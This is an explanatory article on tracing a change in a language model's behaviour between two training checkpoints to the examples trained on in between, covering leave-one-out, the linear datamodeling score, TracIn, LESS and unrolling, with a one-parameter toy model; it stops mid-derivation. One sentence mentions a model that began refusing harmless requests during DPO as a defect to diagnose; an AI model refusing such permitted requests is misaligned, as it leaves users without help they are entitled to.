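# Tracing a change in a model's behaviour between two checkpoints to its training data

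## What does it mean to trace a change between two checkpoints to training data?

Training data attribution is the branch of machine learning that links a trained model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. Most work in the field tries to find the examples behind a given output of one finished model. A narrower problem is to explain a difference between two checkpoints, which are copies of the same model saved at different points in training. For example, the later checkpoint might refuse a request that the earlier one answered, or get a fact right that the earlier one got wrong. The goal is to find which of the examples the model trained on between the two checkpoints caused the change.

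Some vocabulary first. A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model; θ stands for all of them together. The *loss* is a number for how badly the model does on an example. For language models it is usually the negative log-probability of the example's text, so it falls as the model comes to give that text more probability. The *gradient* of the loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter. One *training step* moves the parameters a short way against the gradient:

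θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηₜ gₜ

Here gₜ is the average gradient over a *batch*, the group of examples used in that step, and ηₜ is the learning rate, or step size. This update rule is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Language model developers mostly use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each step using running averages of past gradients and of their squares.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's parameters at one step of training. The steps between two checkpoints, together with the examples used in them, form the *window*. The window may be a hundred steps of pretraining, the long first stage on general text, or a whole later stage such as supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues training on example answers to prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and its loss falls as the model raises the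 probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) poses the problem for DPO, with an initial checkpoint, a fine-tuned one and a prompt to which the two respond differently.

### The change that needs explaining

The *behaviour measure* f is a number computed from any checkpoint on a chosen *query*, which may be a prompt, a text or a set of prompts. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the loss, the margin between answers and the log-probability as usual choices. If θ₀ is the earlier checkpoint and θₙ is the checkpoint n steps later, the change is f(θₙ) − f(θ₀). Both values are easy to measure, and the training log lists the examples used between the checkpoints, but the link between those examples and the change is unknown.

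It is worth first confirming that the behaviour changed, because multiple-choice answers can flip by chance, and a search for the training examples behind a chance flip will still return a ranked list. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change in the measure that exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the metric and the application, and the paper's worked example uses 10 percentage points. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) also require the change to persist. They studied facts that the openly released OLMo 2 language models learn during pretraining. They counted a fact as learned at a checkpoint only if the model had got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint and then kept getting it right up to a later cut-off, which was step 10,000 for the 1-billion-parameter model and step 30,000 for the 7-billion-parameter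 model.

### Shares and removals

"Which examples caused the change?" combines two questions. The first is on which steps the measure moved, and which examples those steps used. The part of the change that happened on the steps that used an example is that example's *share of the change*. The second is how much the measure at the later checkpoint would have differed if the example had been absent from the window, which is the example's *removal effect*.

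A model with a single parameter w is enough to pull them apart. Let w start at 0, with a step size of 0.5. The window holds two identical examples, A and B, one per step, and the loss on each of them, and on the query as well, is ½(w − 2)². The gradient is w − 2. The step on A therefore moves w from 0 to 1, and the step on B moves it from 1 to 1.5. The query loss goes from 2 to 0.5 and then to 0.125. So A's share of the fall is 1.5 and B's is 0.375. Now run the window again with something missing:

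| Examples in the window | Final w | Final query loss | Rise over the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| neither | 0 | 2 | 1.875 |

A's share is four times B's, but their removal effects are equal, as one would expect of identical examples. A has the larger share only because it came first, when there was more loss to remove, so swapping their order would also swap their shares.

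Unlike removal effects, shares add up. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) define an example's ideal share as the total drop in the query's loss over the steps that used the example. Their method, TracIn, is based on this idea. With one example per step, each drop belongs to exactly one example, so the shares sum to the whole change: 1.5 + 0.375 = 1.875. The two removal effects sum to only 0.75, although removing both examples raises the query's loss by 1.875.

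Pruthi and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer shares. They argue that when the data contain copies or near copies of an example, deleting one is likely to have no effect, even though the copies together matter a great deal. The same thing happens in the toy model. With ten copies instead of two, the loss falls from 2 to about two millionths, and leaving out any one copy raises the final loss by only about six millionths.

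That is a good argument against treating a small removal effect as proof of irrelevance, but it gives little reason to use shares to decide what to delete. A's share would predict that removing A raises the loss by 1.5, when the actual increase is 0.375. A better way to handle redundancy is to measure the effect of removing related examples as a group. In their survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note that related examples often have a joint effect much larger than the sum of their individual effects, as A and B do here. This is normal for language models because of redundant web text and templated fine-tuning data, so a single document's removal effect will often be the least informative number available about it.

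Shares are also hard to assign when training uses batches. If a step processes 512 examples at once, the drop in loss on that step results from all of them together. Pruthi and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to divide it exactly, so TracIn divides an approximation instead. Measuring a removal effect doesn't require dividing the drop, because one can always take a single example out of the batch and run the step again.

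### Leaving one example out

The classical definition of a removal effect is *leave-one-out* retraining. Train on the dataset D, train again on D without the example z, and subtract:

LOO(z) = f(θ trained on D without z) − f(θ trained on D)

Doing this for every example takes one additional training run per example, which rules it out for any sizeable dataset. A more basic problem for the two-checkpoint case is that the formula does not specify which training run it refers to.

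Training involves chance, in the starting parameters and in the shuffling of the data, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) therefore splits the expected squared error of any prediction of f into two parts. The first is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome over reruns. The second is the variance of the outcomes around that average, which no attribution method can reduce because the data are the same in every rerun. The average is the right target for a question about a training recipe, but someone with two checkpoints is asking about the run that produced them. Ilyas and Engstrom call this case single-model attribution. It fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the outcome can vary only with the data themselves.

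Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, formalise the matching version of leave-one-out, which they credit to Hara and co-authors (2019). Suppose step s used the example z. Repeat step s from the recorded parameters θₛ without z's gradient:

θ′ₛ₊₁ = θₛ − ηₛ × (the batch gradient without z's term)

Training then continues to the end of the window with the recorded batches and learning rates. The effect of the omission is f(θ′ₙ) − f(θₙ). Because the parameters are different, all the later gradients are slightly different too, so the effect of an early omission can grow or fade before the later checkpoint.

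In this definition, omitting an example leaves its step empty, and no other example moves up to fill it, so identical examples can have different removal effects. If the second step in the toy model has half the step size, 0.25, the full run ends at w = 1.25 with a query loss of 0.28. Without A, only B's smaller step moves w, which ends at 0.5 with a loss of 1.13. Without B, w ends at 1 with a loss of 0.5. The removal effects are therefore 0.84 for A and 0.22 for B. Ordinary leave-one-out cannot separate the two examples even in principle, because removing either one leaves the same dataset.

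The single-run version removes an example z from only one step. Pretraining often uses each document only once, in which case removing z from that step removes it from the whole window. Fine-tuning may use the same examples several times, and removing z from one step is then a much smaller change than removing it from all of them.

A recorded run is also less repeatable than the definition suggests. Nadkarni and colleagues retrained OLMo 2 from the same checkpoint on the same batches in the same order and still got different results, which they attribute to noise from splitting the work across many graphics processors. How much such noise grows depends on where the window starts. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment that added a perturbation of nominal size 0.00001 to a small model's weights and then replayed identical batches for 200 steps. Starting from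 the checkpoint at step 2,000, the perturbed run's update differed from the original's by 96 per cent of its size; starting from step 4,000, the difference was 4 per cent. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that such hardware-level error was small compared with the other errors in attribution scores in their own experiments, on networks no larger than a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The two findings are compatible, given how much the starting checkpoint matters. In practice, one has to replay the window a few times with no data removed, because a removal effect smaller than the spread among those replays cannot be measured. Nadkarni and colleagues ran every condition three or five times for this reason.

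### Checking many scores at once

Since nobody can measure the removal effect of every example, attribution methods estimate it, and the estimates need a test. The common one is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, defined for training from scratch. For a window it works as follows. Draw m random sets of examples R₁, …, Rₘ, all of the same size. For each set, add up the estimated removal effects of its members; call the sum Pⱼ. Then rerun the window from the earlier checkpoint without those examples and record the actual difference in the measure, Mⱼ = f(θₙ without Rⱼ) − f(θₙ). The score is

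LDS = ρ( (P₁, …, Pₘ), (M₁, …, Mₘ) )

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, the ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It is 1 if the predictions put the m reruns in the right order and around 0 if they do no better than chance. Park and colleagues add up the scores of the examples that remain, not of those that go, which makes no difference to the ranking once the signs agree. The final figure is an average over queries.

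The equal sizes matter because removing more data usually does more damage, so a method could otherwise score well just by counting examples. In the toy model with its original step sizes, for example, the shares of A and B have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the measured effects across all four rows of the table, even though they get the one interesting comparison, A against B, wrong.

The LDS is attractive because the number of reruns it needs does not grow with the number of examples. Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models suffice. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) apply the score to windows of 100 steps in *MathaMAGICal*, using 48 reruns and eight queries for each main window. But versions of the LDS differ in the ground truth they compare predictions against. Bae and colleagues average over 5 to 100 retrainings on each subset, each with fresh randomness, so their LDS tests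 predictions about how a training recipe behaves on average. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the randomness fixed and test predictions about one run. Only the second version bears directly on two given checkpoints, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

The LDS depends only on the order of the estimates, so estimates that are ten times too large score as well as exact ones. Its sets are also random, and the few top-ranked examples rarely appear together in any of them, so a good LDS is indirect evidence about the effect of removing exactly those examples. A *retraining check* tests that effect more directly by removing or altering the top-scored examples, training again from the earlier checkpoint and measuring the behaviour.

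### What the earlier checkpoint holds fixed

Restarting from a saved checkpoint makes all of these reruns practical, but it also changes what they measure. The full run and every altered run start with everything the model learned before the window, so the comparison can't credit any example from before the window. Ilyas and Engstrom note this limit for a shortcut in their own method, which treats a model some hundreds of steps into training as the starting point and therefore analyses only the data that came afterwards.

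An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much we can miss by tracing a change only to the data used between two checkpoints. They pretrained two 86-million-parameter models without any arithmetic, one on code and one on web text, then trained both for a matched phase of 800 steps on arithmetic problems. On 200 test problems of a kind absent from training, the model pretrained on code solved 130 and the other solved 26. Within each phase, the attribution scores predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly, with an LDS above 0.99. But scores for the arithmetic phase could not explain the fivefold gap, because its cause lay in the earlier pretraining.

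The OLMo 2 experiments support the same conclusion, but less clearly. Nadkarni and colleagues took facts that a model had first learned in a given window, such as Paris being the capital of France, and replaced every document in the window that mentioned both terms. Accuracy on those facts dropped after retraining, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the level of always guessing the most common answer. Their possible explanations include earlier documents and indirect chains of facts within the window. When they replaced every document that mentioned either term, between 17 and 44 per cent of the window, the model no longer learned those facts, while its accuracy on other facts barely changed. The window's data were therefore necessary for the change, but an experiment confined to the window cannot show whether they would have been sufficient from a different starting point.

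The narrower question is still the right one for many purposes. A developer whose model started refusing harmless requests during a DPO run can change the DPO data and will not redo the pretraining. When attributing the change to particular examples, the developer just has to specify that they produced it in the model as it was when the DPO run began.

### The records

All of this presupposes that someone kept the right files.

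- The order of the data, down to which examples were in which batch at which step. A list of the datasets is not enough, because shares depend on order and a single-run removal effect refers to one particular step.
- The learning rate at every step. In the toy model, halving one of them was enough to set two identical examples apart.
- The optimizer state at the earlier checkpoint. For Adam this means the two running averages as well as the parameters. Without them the first updates of a replay differ from the original ones before anyone has removed anything.
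- The checkpoints themselves. The earlier one is indispensable for retraining, and shares call for more. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that exact per-example contributions require the parameters at every step, while public releases usually offer only sparse checkpoints. Its approximation from sparse checkpoints correlated with the exact values in all three stretches of training it examined, and much better late in training, when the parameters move less from one checkpoint to the next.

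Deng and colleagues consider the batches, their order and the learning rates easy to recover, because replaying the training log reproduces them. This requires access to the log, so outsiders depend on fully open models. Nadkarni and colleagues chose OLMo 2 because its release included everything on this list.

Gaps between checkpoints are the easiest defect to fix, because replaying the training can fill them. For the larger OLMo 2 model, Nadkarni and colleagues restarted from the released checkpoints at steps 2,000 and 3,000 and saved new ones 150 steps later, which gave them shorter windows. For the smaller model, they reran the first 10,000 steps from scratch and saved a checkpoint every 500 steps.

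## How does TracIn divide a change among the examples?

Pruthi and colleagues start from an example's ideal share of the change, which is exact but works only when each step uses a single example. They then add approximations so that the method works on ordinary training and needs only a few saved checkpoints. The one-parameter model of A and B, with its loss of ½(w − 2)² and step size of 0.5, shows the error each approximation introduces.

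### From drops in loss to dot products

Write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss on an example z at parameters θ, and q for the query. In symbols, the ideal share, or ideal score, of z is

ideal(z) = Σ [ ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ], summed over the steps t that used z

These scores sum to the whole change because the losses in between cancel. The loss after one step is also the loss before the next, so it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. Only the two ends remain:

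Σ ideal(z) over all z = ℓ(θ₀, q) − ℓ(θₙ, q)

Pruthi and colleagues prove this for a whole training run, but the cancellation works between any two checkpoints. If the ideal scores include only the steps between those checkpoints, they sum to the change over those steps.

"Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" calls an example with a positive score a *proponent*, because it reduced the query's loss, and one with a negative score an *opponent*. The paper also calls the ideal score impractical, because computing it requires knowing the query during training. That is less of an obstacle for someone comparing two checkpoints, who has already chosen the query and can record its loss at every step while replaying the window. Dividing a batch's effect on the loss among its examples is harder and requires an approximation.

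If a step is small, the query's loss changes by roughly its slope times the distance moved:

ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ℓ(θₜ, q) + ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · (θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

A step of SGD on z moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇ℓ(θₜ, z). Substituting this gives

ℓ(θₜ, q) − ℓ(θₜ₊₁, q) ≈ ηₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z)

The right-hand side is the learning rate times the *gradient dot product*, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. The dot product is large and positive when a step on z moves the parameters in a direction that also lowers the query's loss. The TracIn score of z is the sum of the right-hand side over the steps that used z.

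In the toy model, both gradients are −2 on A's step, so A scores 0.5 × (−2) × (−2) = 2.0, against a true share of 1.5. On B's step both are −1, so B scores 0.5, against a true share of 0.375. Both scores are a third too high because the approximation uses the slope at the start of the step, and the slope flattens along the way. With a step size of 0.05, the excess would be under 3 per cent. The scores sum to 2.5, but the loss fell by 1.875, so from here on the scores add up to the total change only approximately. Pruthi and colleagues suggest checking the approximation by comparing the predicted drop on a step with the measured one.

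### Splitting a batch

When a step uses a batch of b examples, SGD moves along the average of their gradients. The predicted drop in the query's loss is then already a sum with one term per example:

(ηₜ / b) Σ ∇ℓ(θₜ, q) · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), summed over the examples z in the batch

TracIn gives each example its own term instead of dividing the measured drop equally. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that equal division would not separate the examples that improved the prediction from those that made it worse. Suppose A shares its batch with an example C whose loss is ½(w + 2)². At w = 0 their gradients are −2 and 2, which average to zero, so neither w nor the query's loss changes. Equal division therefore gives both examples a score of 0, while TracIn gives A a score of 1.0 and C a score of −1.0. TracIn's scores are more informative because the step would have moved w if either example had been missing.

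### Checkpoints in place of steps

TracIn in this form needs the parameters at every step. *TracInCP*, the version that most people use, takes gradients only at saved checkpoints:

TracInCP(z) = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(θᵢ, q) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z), summed over the saved checkpoints i

Here ηᵢ is the learning rate in the stretch of training that ends at checkpoint i. The derivation assumes that this rate is constant within a stretch and that the model trains on each example exactly once per stretch, as happens when there is one checkpoint per *epoch* (a full pass through the data). It uses the gradient at the next checkpoint to approximate the gradient when the model trained on the example. The published formula also drops the 1/b, which changes the scale of the scores but not their ranking if the batch size is constant.

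These assumptions suit fine-tuning over several epochs. They do not suit a slice of pretraining, where training never touches most of the dataset. TracInCP also produces a score for any text at all. Pruthi and colleagues interpret the score of a text outside the training data as the influence it would have had if training had visited it at those checkpoints. To explain a window, then, one has to take the terms from the training log:

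window score(z) = Σ (ηₜ / b) ∇ℓ(θ꜀, q) · ∇ℓ(θ꜀, z), summed over the steps t in the window that used z

where θ꜀ is the saved checkpoint nearest to step t. An example that the window did not use gets no terms, and an example that it used three times gets three. If every step has its own checkpoint, the formula is TracIn again.

How much the choice of checkpoint matters is easy to see in the toy model:

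| Gradients taken at | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| each example's own step (TracIn) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| w = 0 only | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| w = 1 only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| w = 1.5 only | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| true shares | 1.5 | 0.375 | 1.875 |

A and B get the same score at any single checkpoint, because they are identical and the formula no longer includes their order. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an improvement, since the order would be different in another run. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that the TracIn scores of identical copies can differ by several orders of magnitude, depending on which batches the copies fell into. Equal scores also match the effects of removing A or B, which are equal, but they no longer describe what happened at each step of this run.

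A more serious problem is that the scores are sixteen times larger at the earlier checkpoint than at the later one. At w = 0 the query still has a large loss and a steep slope, so any relevant example gets a high score. By w = 1.5 the model has mostly learned the query, and the gradients have shrunk to a quarter of their earlier size. Averaging the two ends gives 1.06 for each example and a sum of 2.125. This is tolerable only because the slope in this model changes at a steady rate. If the loss on a query fell abruptly in the middle of a long window, the gradients at both ends could miss the steps that caused the fall.

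The checkpoints should come from the parts of training where the query's loss was falling, and should be closer together where it fell faster. Pruthi and colleagues also advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, where the loss fluctuates, or from after convergence, where the gradients are tiny. Someone with only two distant checkpoints can replay the training between them, record the query's loss, and save new checkpoints where it changed.

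For a short window, it may be better to use TracIn than TracInCP. TracInCP computes a gradient for every example in the window at each checkpoint, while TracIn computes one gradient per example each time a step uses it, plus one query gradient per step. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that TracInCP is usually slower in practice. If training used each example once in the window, replaying the window with gradients at every step will often take less compute than scoring every example at four checkpoints, and it is more accurate.

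### The original experiments

Pruthi and colleagues tested the method in 2020, mainly on image classifiers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, they trained a network with 240,000 parameters and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss for 100 test images at every training step. The correlation was 0.978. This supports the first-order approximation well in a small network, but errors of scale don't affect a correlation. In the toy model, the correlation would be perfect even though every first-order score is exactly four thirds of the true share. The test also covered only the total change for each batch, not how the method divides that total among the examples.

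In the best-known test of TracIn, researchers took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and changed 10 per cent of the labels to the wrong class that a trained model had rated most likely. They trained a new model on the altered data and ranked the images by *self-influence*, the TracInCP score of an image with itself as the query. The first 20 per cent of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. Two rival methods, influence functions and representer points, found less than half in the first 20 per cent of theirs.

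The dot product of a gradient with itself is its squared length, so an image's self-influence only adds up how large its gradients were. The experiment therefore shows that mislabelled images have large gradients, but it doesn't show that TracIn can find the training images that changed the prediction on a different image, which is what tracing a change in behaviour requires.

A side result of the same experiment matters more for windows, because it shows that the ranking depends on the checkpoint. The top tenth of the ranking had a larger share of mislabelled deer and frogs with the checkpoint from epoch 30, and of mislabelled trucks with the one from epoch 150. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to recognise different classes at different times. On MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed with step-by-step TracIn better than the last checkpoint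 did. Adding more checkpoints improved the agreement, especially when they came from periods when the loss was falling rapidly.

### Why examples with large gradients dominate

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed query at one checkpoint, an example's rank therefore depends on both the length of its gradient and how well that gradient lines up with the query's. An example with a cosine of 0.01 and a gradient of length 100 ranks above one with a cosine of 0.9 and a gradient of length 1. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that gradient lengths in a training set can vary by several orders of magnitude, so such cases are common. The longest gradients usually come from examples that the model predicts wrongly or without confidence, and TracIn rates these examples as influential whatever the query is.

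Pruthi and colleagues had this problem with a classifier of Wikipedia abstracts. The same misclassified training examples were strong proponents or opponents for many different queries, so they removed misclassified examples before reading the lists. The remaining examples made more sense. For an article on Manuel Azaña, president of Spain during the Civil War, the top opponents were three articles labelled "artist". One was about a Polish poet who was also a politician, one about a boy-band singer whose abstract also calls him a politician, and one about an Irish musician whose father is a politician.

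A common remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, which turns the dot product into a cosine. Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, give some evidence that this helps. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on two mixtures of four small synthetic datasets, and measured each dataset's effect by training without it. Dot products at the last checkpoint ranked the wrong dataset first in both mixtures, and so did TracIn with several checkpoints. Cosines at the last checkpoint ranked all four datasets correctly in both. But ranking four datasets is much easier than ranking thousands of examples.

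Normalisation also discards real information, because an SGD step on an example with a larger gradient does move the parameters further. In the toy model, the cosine between either example's gradient and the query's is 1 everywhere below w = 2, even at w = 1.99, where a step on A would move w by only 0.005. The sum of the cosines has no meaning either. Normalising the query's gradient also removes the difference between checkpoints where the query was being learned quickly and those where it had stopped changing, so w = 0 and w = 1.5 would count equally in the toy model. Dividing only by the length of the training example's gradient keeps that difference. Cosines are a reasonable way to search for related examples, but an estimate of how much of the change belongs to an example has to keep the gradients' lengths.

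### LESS

*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapted TracInCP to the fine-tuning of language models. The goal was to use a few examples of a target task to select the 5 per cent of some 270,000 instruction examples that would most improve a model on that task.

They first had to deal with the optimizer. Write m for Adam's running average of past gradients and v for that of their squares. For a new gradient g, and leaving out a correction that matters mainly in early steps, Adam moves each parameter by −η times

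Γ = (β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) / √(β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² + ε)

where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change and ε is a small constant. The first-order argument still holds if Γ replaces the training example's gradient. The query keeps its ordinary gradient, which is the slope of its loss. Computing Γ requires the saved optimizer state, and the correction brought only a modest gain. On three benchmarks, a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters averaged 50.5 after training on data selected with the Adam formula, 49.7 with the SGD formula and 46.0 with random data.

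The Adam formula also measures each example's share poorly. Γ is the step that Adam would take if it saw z next. β₁ is usually 0.9, so z's own gradient has a weight of 0.1 in the numerator and gradients from earlier steps make up the rest, which means that much of the step may be due to other examples. This does little harm to a ranking of candidates that share the same history. But when the formula is used to divide the change, it attributes momentum from earlier examples to z and omits what z's gradient contributes to later steps through m.

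Xia and colleagues use cosines instead of dot products because dot products favour short answers. The loss on an answer is an average over its *tokens*, the word pieces that a model reads and writes, and the gradient of this average tends to be smaller for longer answers. The average length was 105 tokens in randomly chosen data and between 11 and 20 in the data selected with dot products, depending on the benchmark. Training on the data selected with dot products gave worse results than training on random data on two of the three benchmarks. Training on the data selected with cosines gave better results than random data on all three, though the selection for one benchmark still averaged only 15 tokens.

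The remaining changes reduce the computing resources needed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced *LoRA*, or low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes only a small number of added parameters. It freezes each original weight matrix W and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and training adjusts only B and A. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. If B has 128 columns and A has 128 rows, they have about 1 million between them. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. For Llama-2-7B, Xia and colleagues used LoRA to train 135 million parameters, under 2 per cent of the model.

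Even those gradients are too large to store for every example. LESS compresses each one to 8,192 numbers by multiplying it by a fixed random matrix with entries of 1 and −1. This *random projection* roughly preserves dot products, up to a known scale. The stored gradients for all the examples at four checkpoints took 17.7 gigabytes, compared with about 290 terabytes without projection. Projection adds a random error of roughly 1/√8192, or 0.011, to a cosine, so a true cosine of 0.01 is indistinguishable from zero.

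The full procedure fine-tunes the model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the data for four epochs, and saves the parameters and optimizer state after each epoch. At each checkpoint it computes the projected Γ of every candidate and the projected gradient of the target examples. A candidate's score is the sum of the cosines between these two vectors at the four checkpoints, each weighted by the average learning rate of its epoch. With the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, training on the top-scoring 5 per cent beat training on a random 5 per cent on all three benchmarks, and beat training on the full dataset on one of them.

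A comparison by Xia and colleagues suggests that gradients from the earlier checkpoint alone may work poorly. Data selected using gradients from the original model, before any fine-tuning, gave an average score of 46.2, barely better than random selection. Using one checkpoint from the short fine-tuning run raised the average to 47.8, and using four raised it to 49.3. Xia and colleagues infer that gradients change substantially at the start of instruction tuning. But part of the gap may arise because the original model came without an optimizer state, so they had to use the SGD formula for it.

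LESS takes its checkpoints from a separate short run, so its scores estimate how useful an example would be for a target task. To explain a change over a window, one would use gradients and optimizer states from checkpoints in that window and score only the examples in the window's log.

The wording of the query is another source of instability. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, wrote five versions of the same target examples that differed only in phrasing or format, and compared the top 5 per cent that each version selected. For Llama-2-7B, the overlap, measured as the number of examples in both selections divided by the number in either, averaged 48 per cent with LESS and 49 per cent with TracIn. For a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the figures were 40 and 36 per cent, and on grade-school mathematics problems the LESS overlap fell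 to 13 per cent. Before naming an example as the cause of a change, it is worth checking that it still ranks highly when the query is rephrased.

### What later steps do to an example's effect

TracIn measures only an example's effect on the step that used it. Xia and colleagues write that it can "only counterfactually reason over one optimization step at a time". The effect of removing an example also depends on all the training that follows.

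Suppose that step s leaves out z. The parameters after that step differ from the original ones by ηₛ∇ℓ(θₛ, z), ignoring the division by batch size. To first order, each later step k multiplies this difference by (I − ηₖHₖ). I is the identity matrix, and Hₖ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's loss, which describes how the loss curves. In the expression that Wang and colleagues use, leaving out z changes the query's loss at the later checkpoint by about

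∇ℓ(θₙ, q) · (I − ηₙ₋₁Hₙ₋₁) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ηₛ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

If the Hessians were zero, the product of brackets would drop out. The remaining expression would differ from TracIn only in that it uses the query's gradient at the end of training instead of at step s, as Hammoudeh and Lowd show for a related method.

In the toy model the curvature is 1 and the step size is 0.5, so each later step halves the difference. Leaving out A puts w at 0 instead of 1 after the first step, a gap of 1. B's step then moves w to 1 without A and to 1.5 with A, which reduces the gap to 0.5. Half of what A contributed to w would have come from B anyway, but A's score of 2.0 does not reflect this. In directions where the loss curves downwards, each later step multiplies the difference by a factor greater than 1, so an example with a small TracIn score can have a large effect on the later checkpoint. Even factors close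 to 1 compound over a long window. A factor of 0.99 applied 500 times leaves less than 1 per cent of the original difference, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it by more than 140.

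## How can one compute what would have happened without an example?

The direct way to measure removal effects is to rerun the window once per example, leaving that example out. This would take about 270,000 reruns for the instruction examples that Xia and colleagues selected from. *Unrolling* instead estimates the removal effect of every example in the window with one pass back through the recorded steps. It calculates how a small change to one step would have carried through all the later ones.

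### How the gap between two runs develops

The factors (I − ηₜHₜ), by which later steps change an example's effect, come from a derivation for SGD by Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*. It follows the gap δₜ = θ′ₜ − θₜ between the run without z and the recorded run, which they call the *SGD-influence* of z at step t. With b examples in the batch, the gap just after the step s that used z is

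δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ / b) ∇ℓ(θₛ, z)

After that, both runs use the same examples but compute their gradients at different parameters. If ḡₜ is the average gradient over the batch, then

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ − ηₜ [ ḡₜ(θ′ₜ) − ḡₜ(θₜ) ]

The bracket is the change in the gradient when the parameters move by δₜ. The Hessian Hₜ is the matrix that converts a small move of the parameters into the resulting change in the gradient, so the bracket is roughly Hₜδₜ, and

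δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ

The estimated removal effect is the gap at the later checkpoint multiplied by the query's gradient there, ∇ℓ(θₙ, q) · δₙ.

The gap between the run with the example and the run without it shrinks in directions where the loss curves upwards, because the run further from the minimum has a steeper gradient and takes a larger step towards it. The gap grows in directions where the loss curves downwards, because the run further from the maximum has the steeper gradient and moves away faster. A large model has both kinds of direction, so an example's effect on one query can fade while its effect on another grows.

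In the toy model, leaving out either A or B lowers w by 0.5 at the later checkpoint, from 1.5 to 1. The query's gradient at that checkpoint is −0.5, so the estimate for each example is (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The two estimates are equal, as the true removal effects are, whereas TracIn scored A four times as high as B. But the true effect is 0.375, so both estimates are a third too low. The estimated change in w is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. The error arises because the estimate uses only the gradient of −0.5, while the query's gradient steepens to −1 as w falls to 1. The estimate therefore omits the second-order term, which is half the curvature times the square of the change in w. That term is ½ × 1 × 0.5² = 0.125, which equals the shortfall.

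Unrolling also takes the order of the data into account. When the step on B is half the size, the estimates are 0.56 for A and 0.19 for B, while the true effects of removing them are 0.84 and 0.22.

Neural networks add an error that the toy model lacks, because the Hessian of their loss changes as the parameters move. For such losses, Hara and colleagues prove an error bound that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it is too loose to be useful over a long window. Wang and colleagues later derived a bound that does not depend on the number of steps, but it requires a particular learning rate schedule and other assumptions that, they acknowledge, simplify real training.

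In early, very small tests, Hara and colleagues trained on 200 examples at a time and reran SGD without each one. They compared the estimated and true rankings of the examples using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match. For logistic regression, tau was between 0.93 and 0.95 on three datasets. For a network with two layers of eight units, it was 0.75 on tabular data and 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and handwritten digits. Influence functions, which use only the final model, scored between 0.27 and 0.54 for the same network. Finding the most influential examples was harder than ranking all of them. On the newsgroup posts, the estimated and true top twenty had about eight examples in common. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because the "true" values came from real reruns but still used the straight-line approximation of the query's loss.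 Under that approximation, 0.25 would count as the correct answer in the toy model.

Another of their experiments is close to the two-checkpoint case. They trained image classifiers for 20 epochs and estimated which images raised the validation loss. They then retrained, using all the images for 19 epochs and leaving out the images estimated to raise it most in the twentieth. Leaving out between 10 and 100 images significantly reduced the test error on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Unrolling only the last epoch worked about as well as unrolling all twenty.

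### One pass backwards

Following δ forwards for every example would cost as much as the reruns. Hara and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the same factors in the opposite order, starting from the query. Let u be the query's gradient at the later checkpoint. Then go back through the window one step at a time. At each step, every example z in the batch gets the score (ηₜ / b) u · ∇ℓ(θₜ, z), and u changes to

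u ← u − ηₜHₜu

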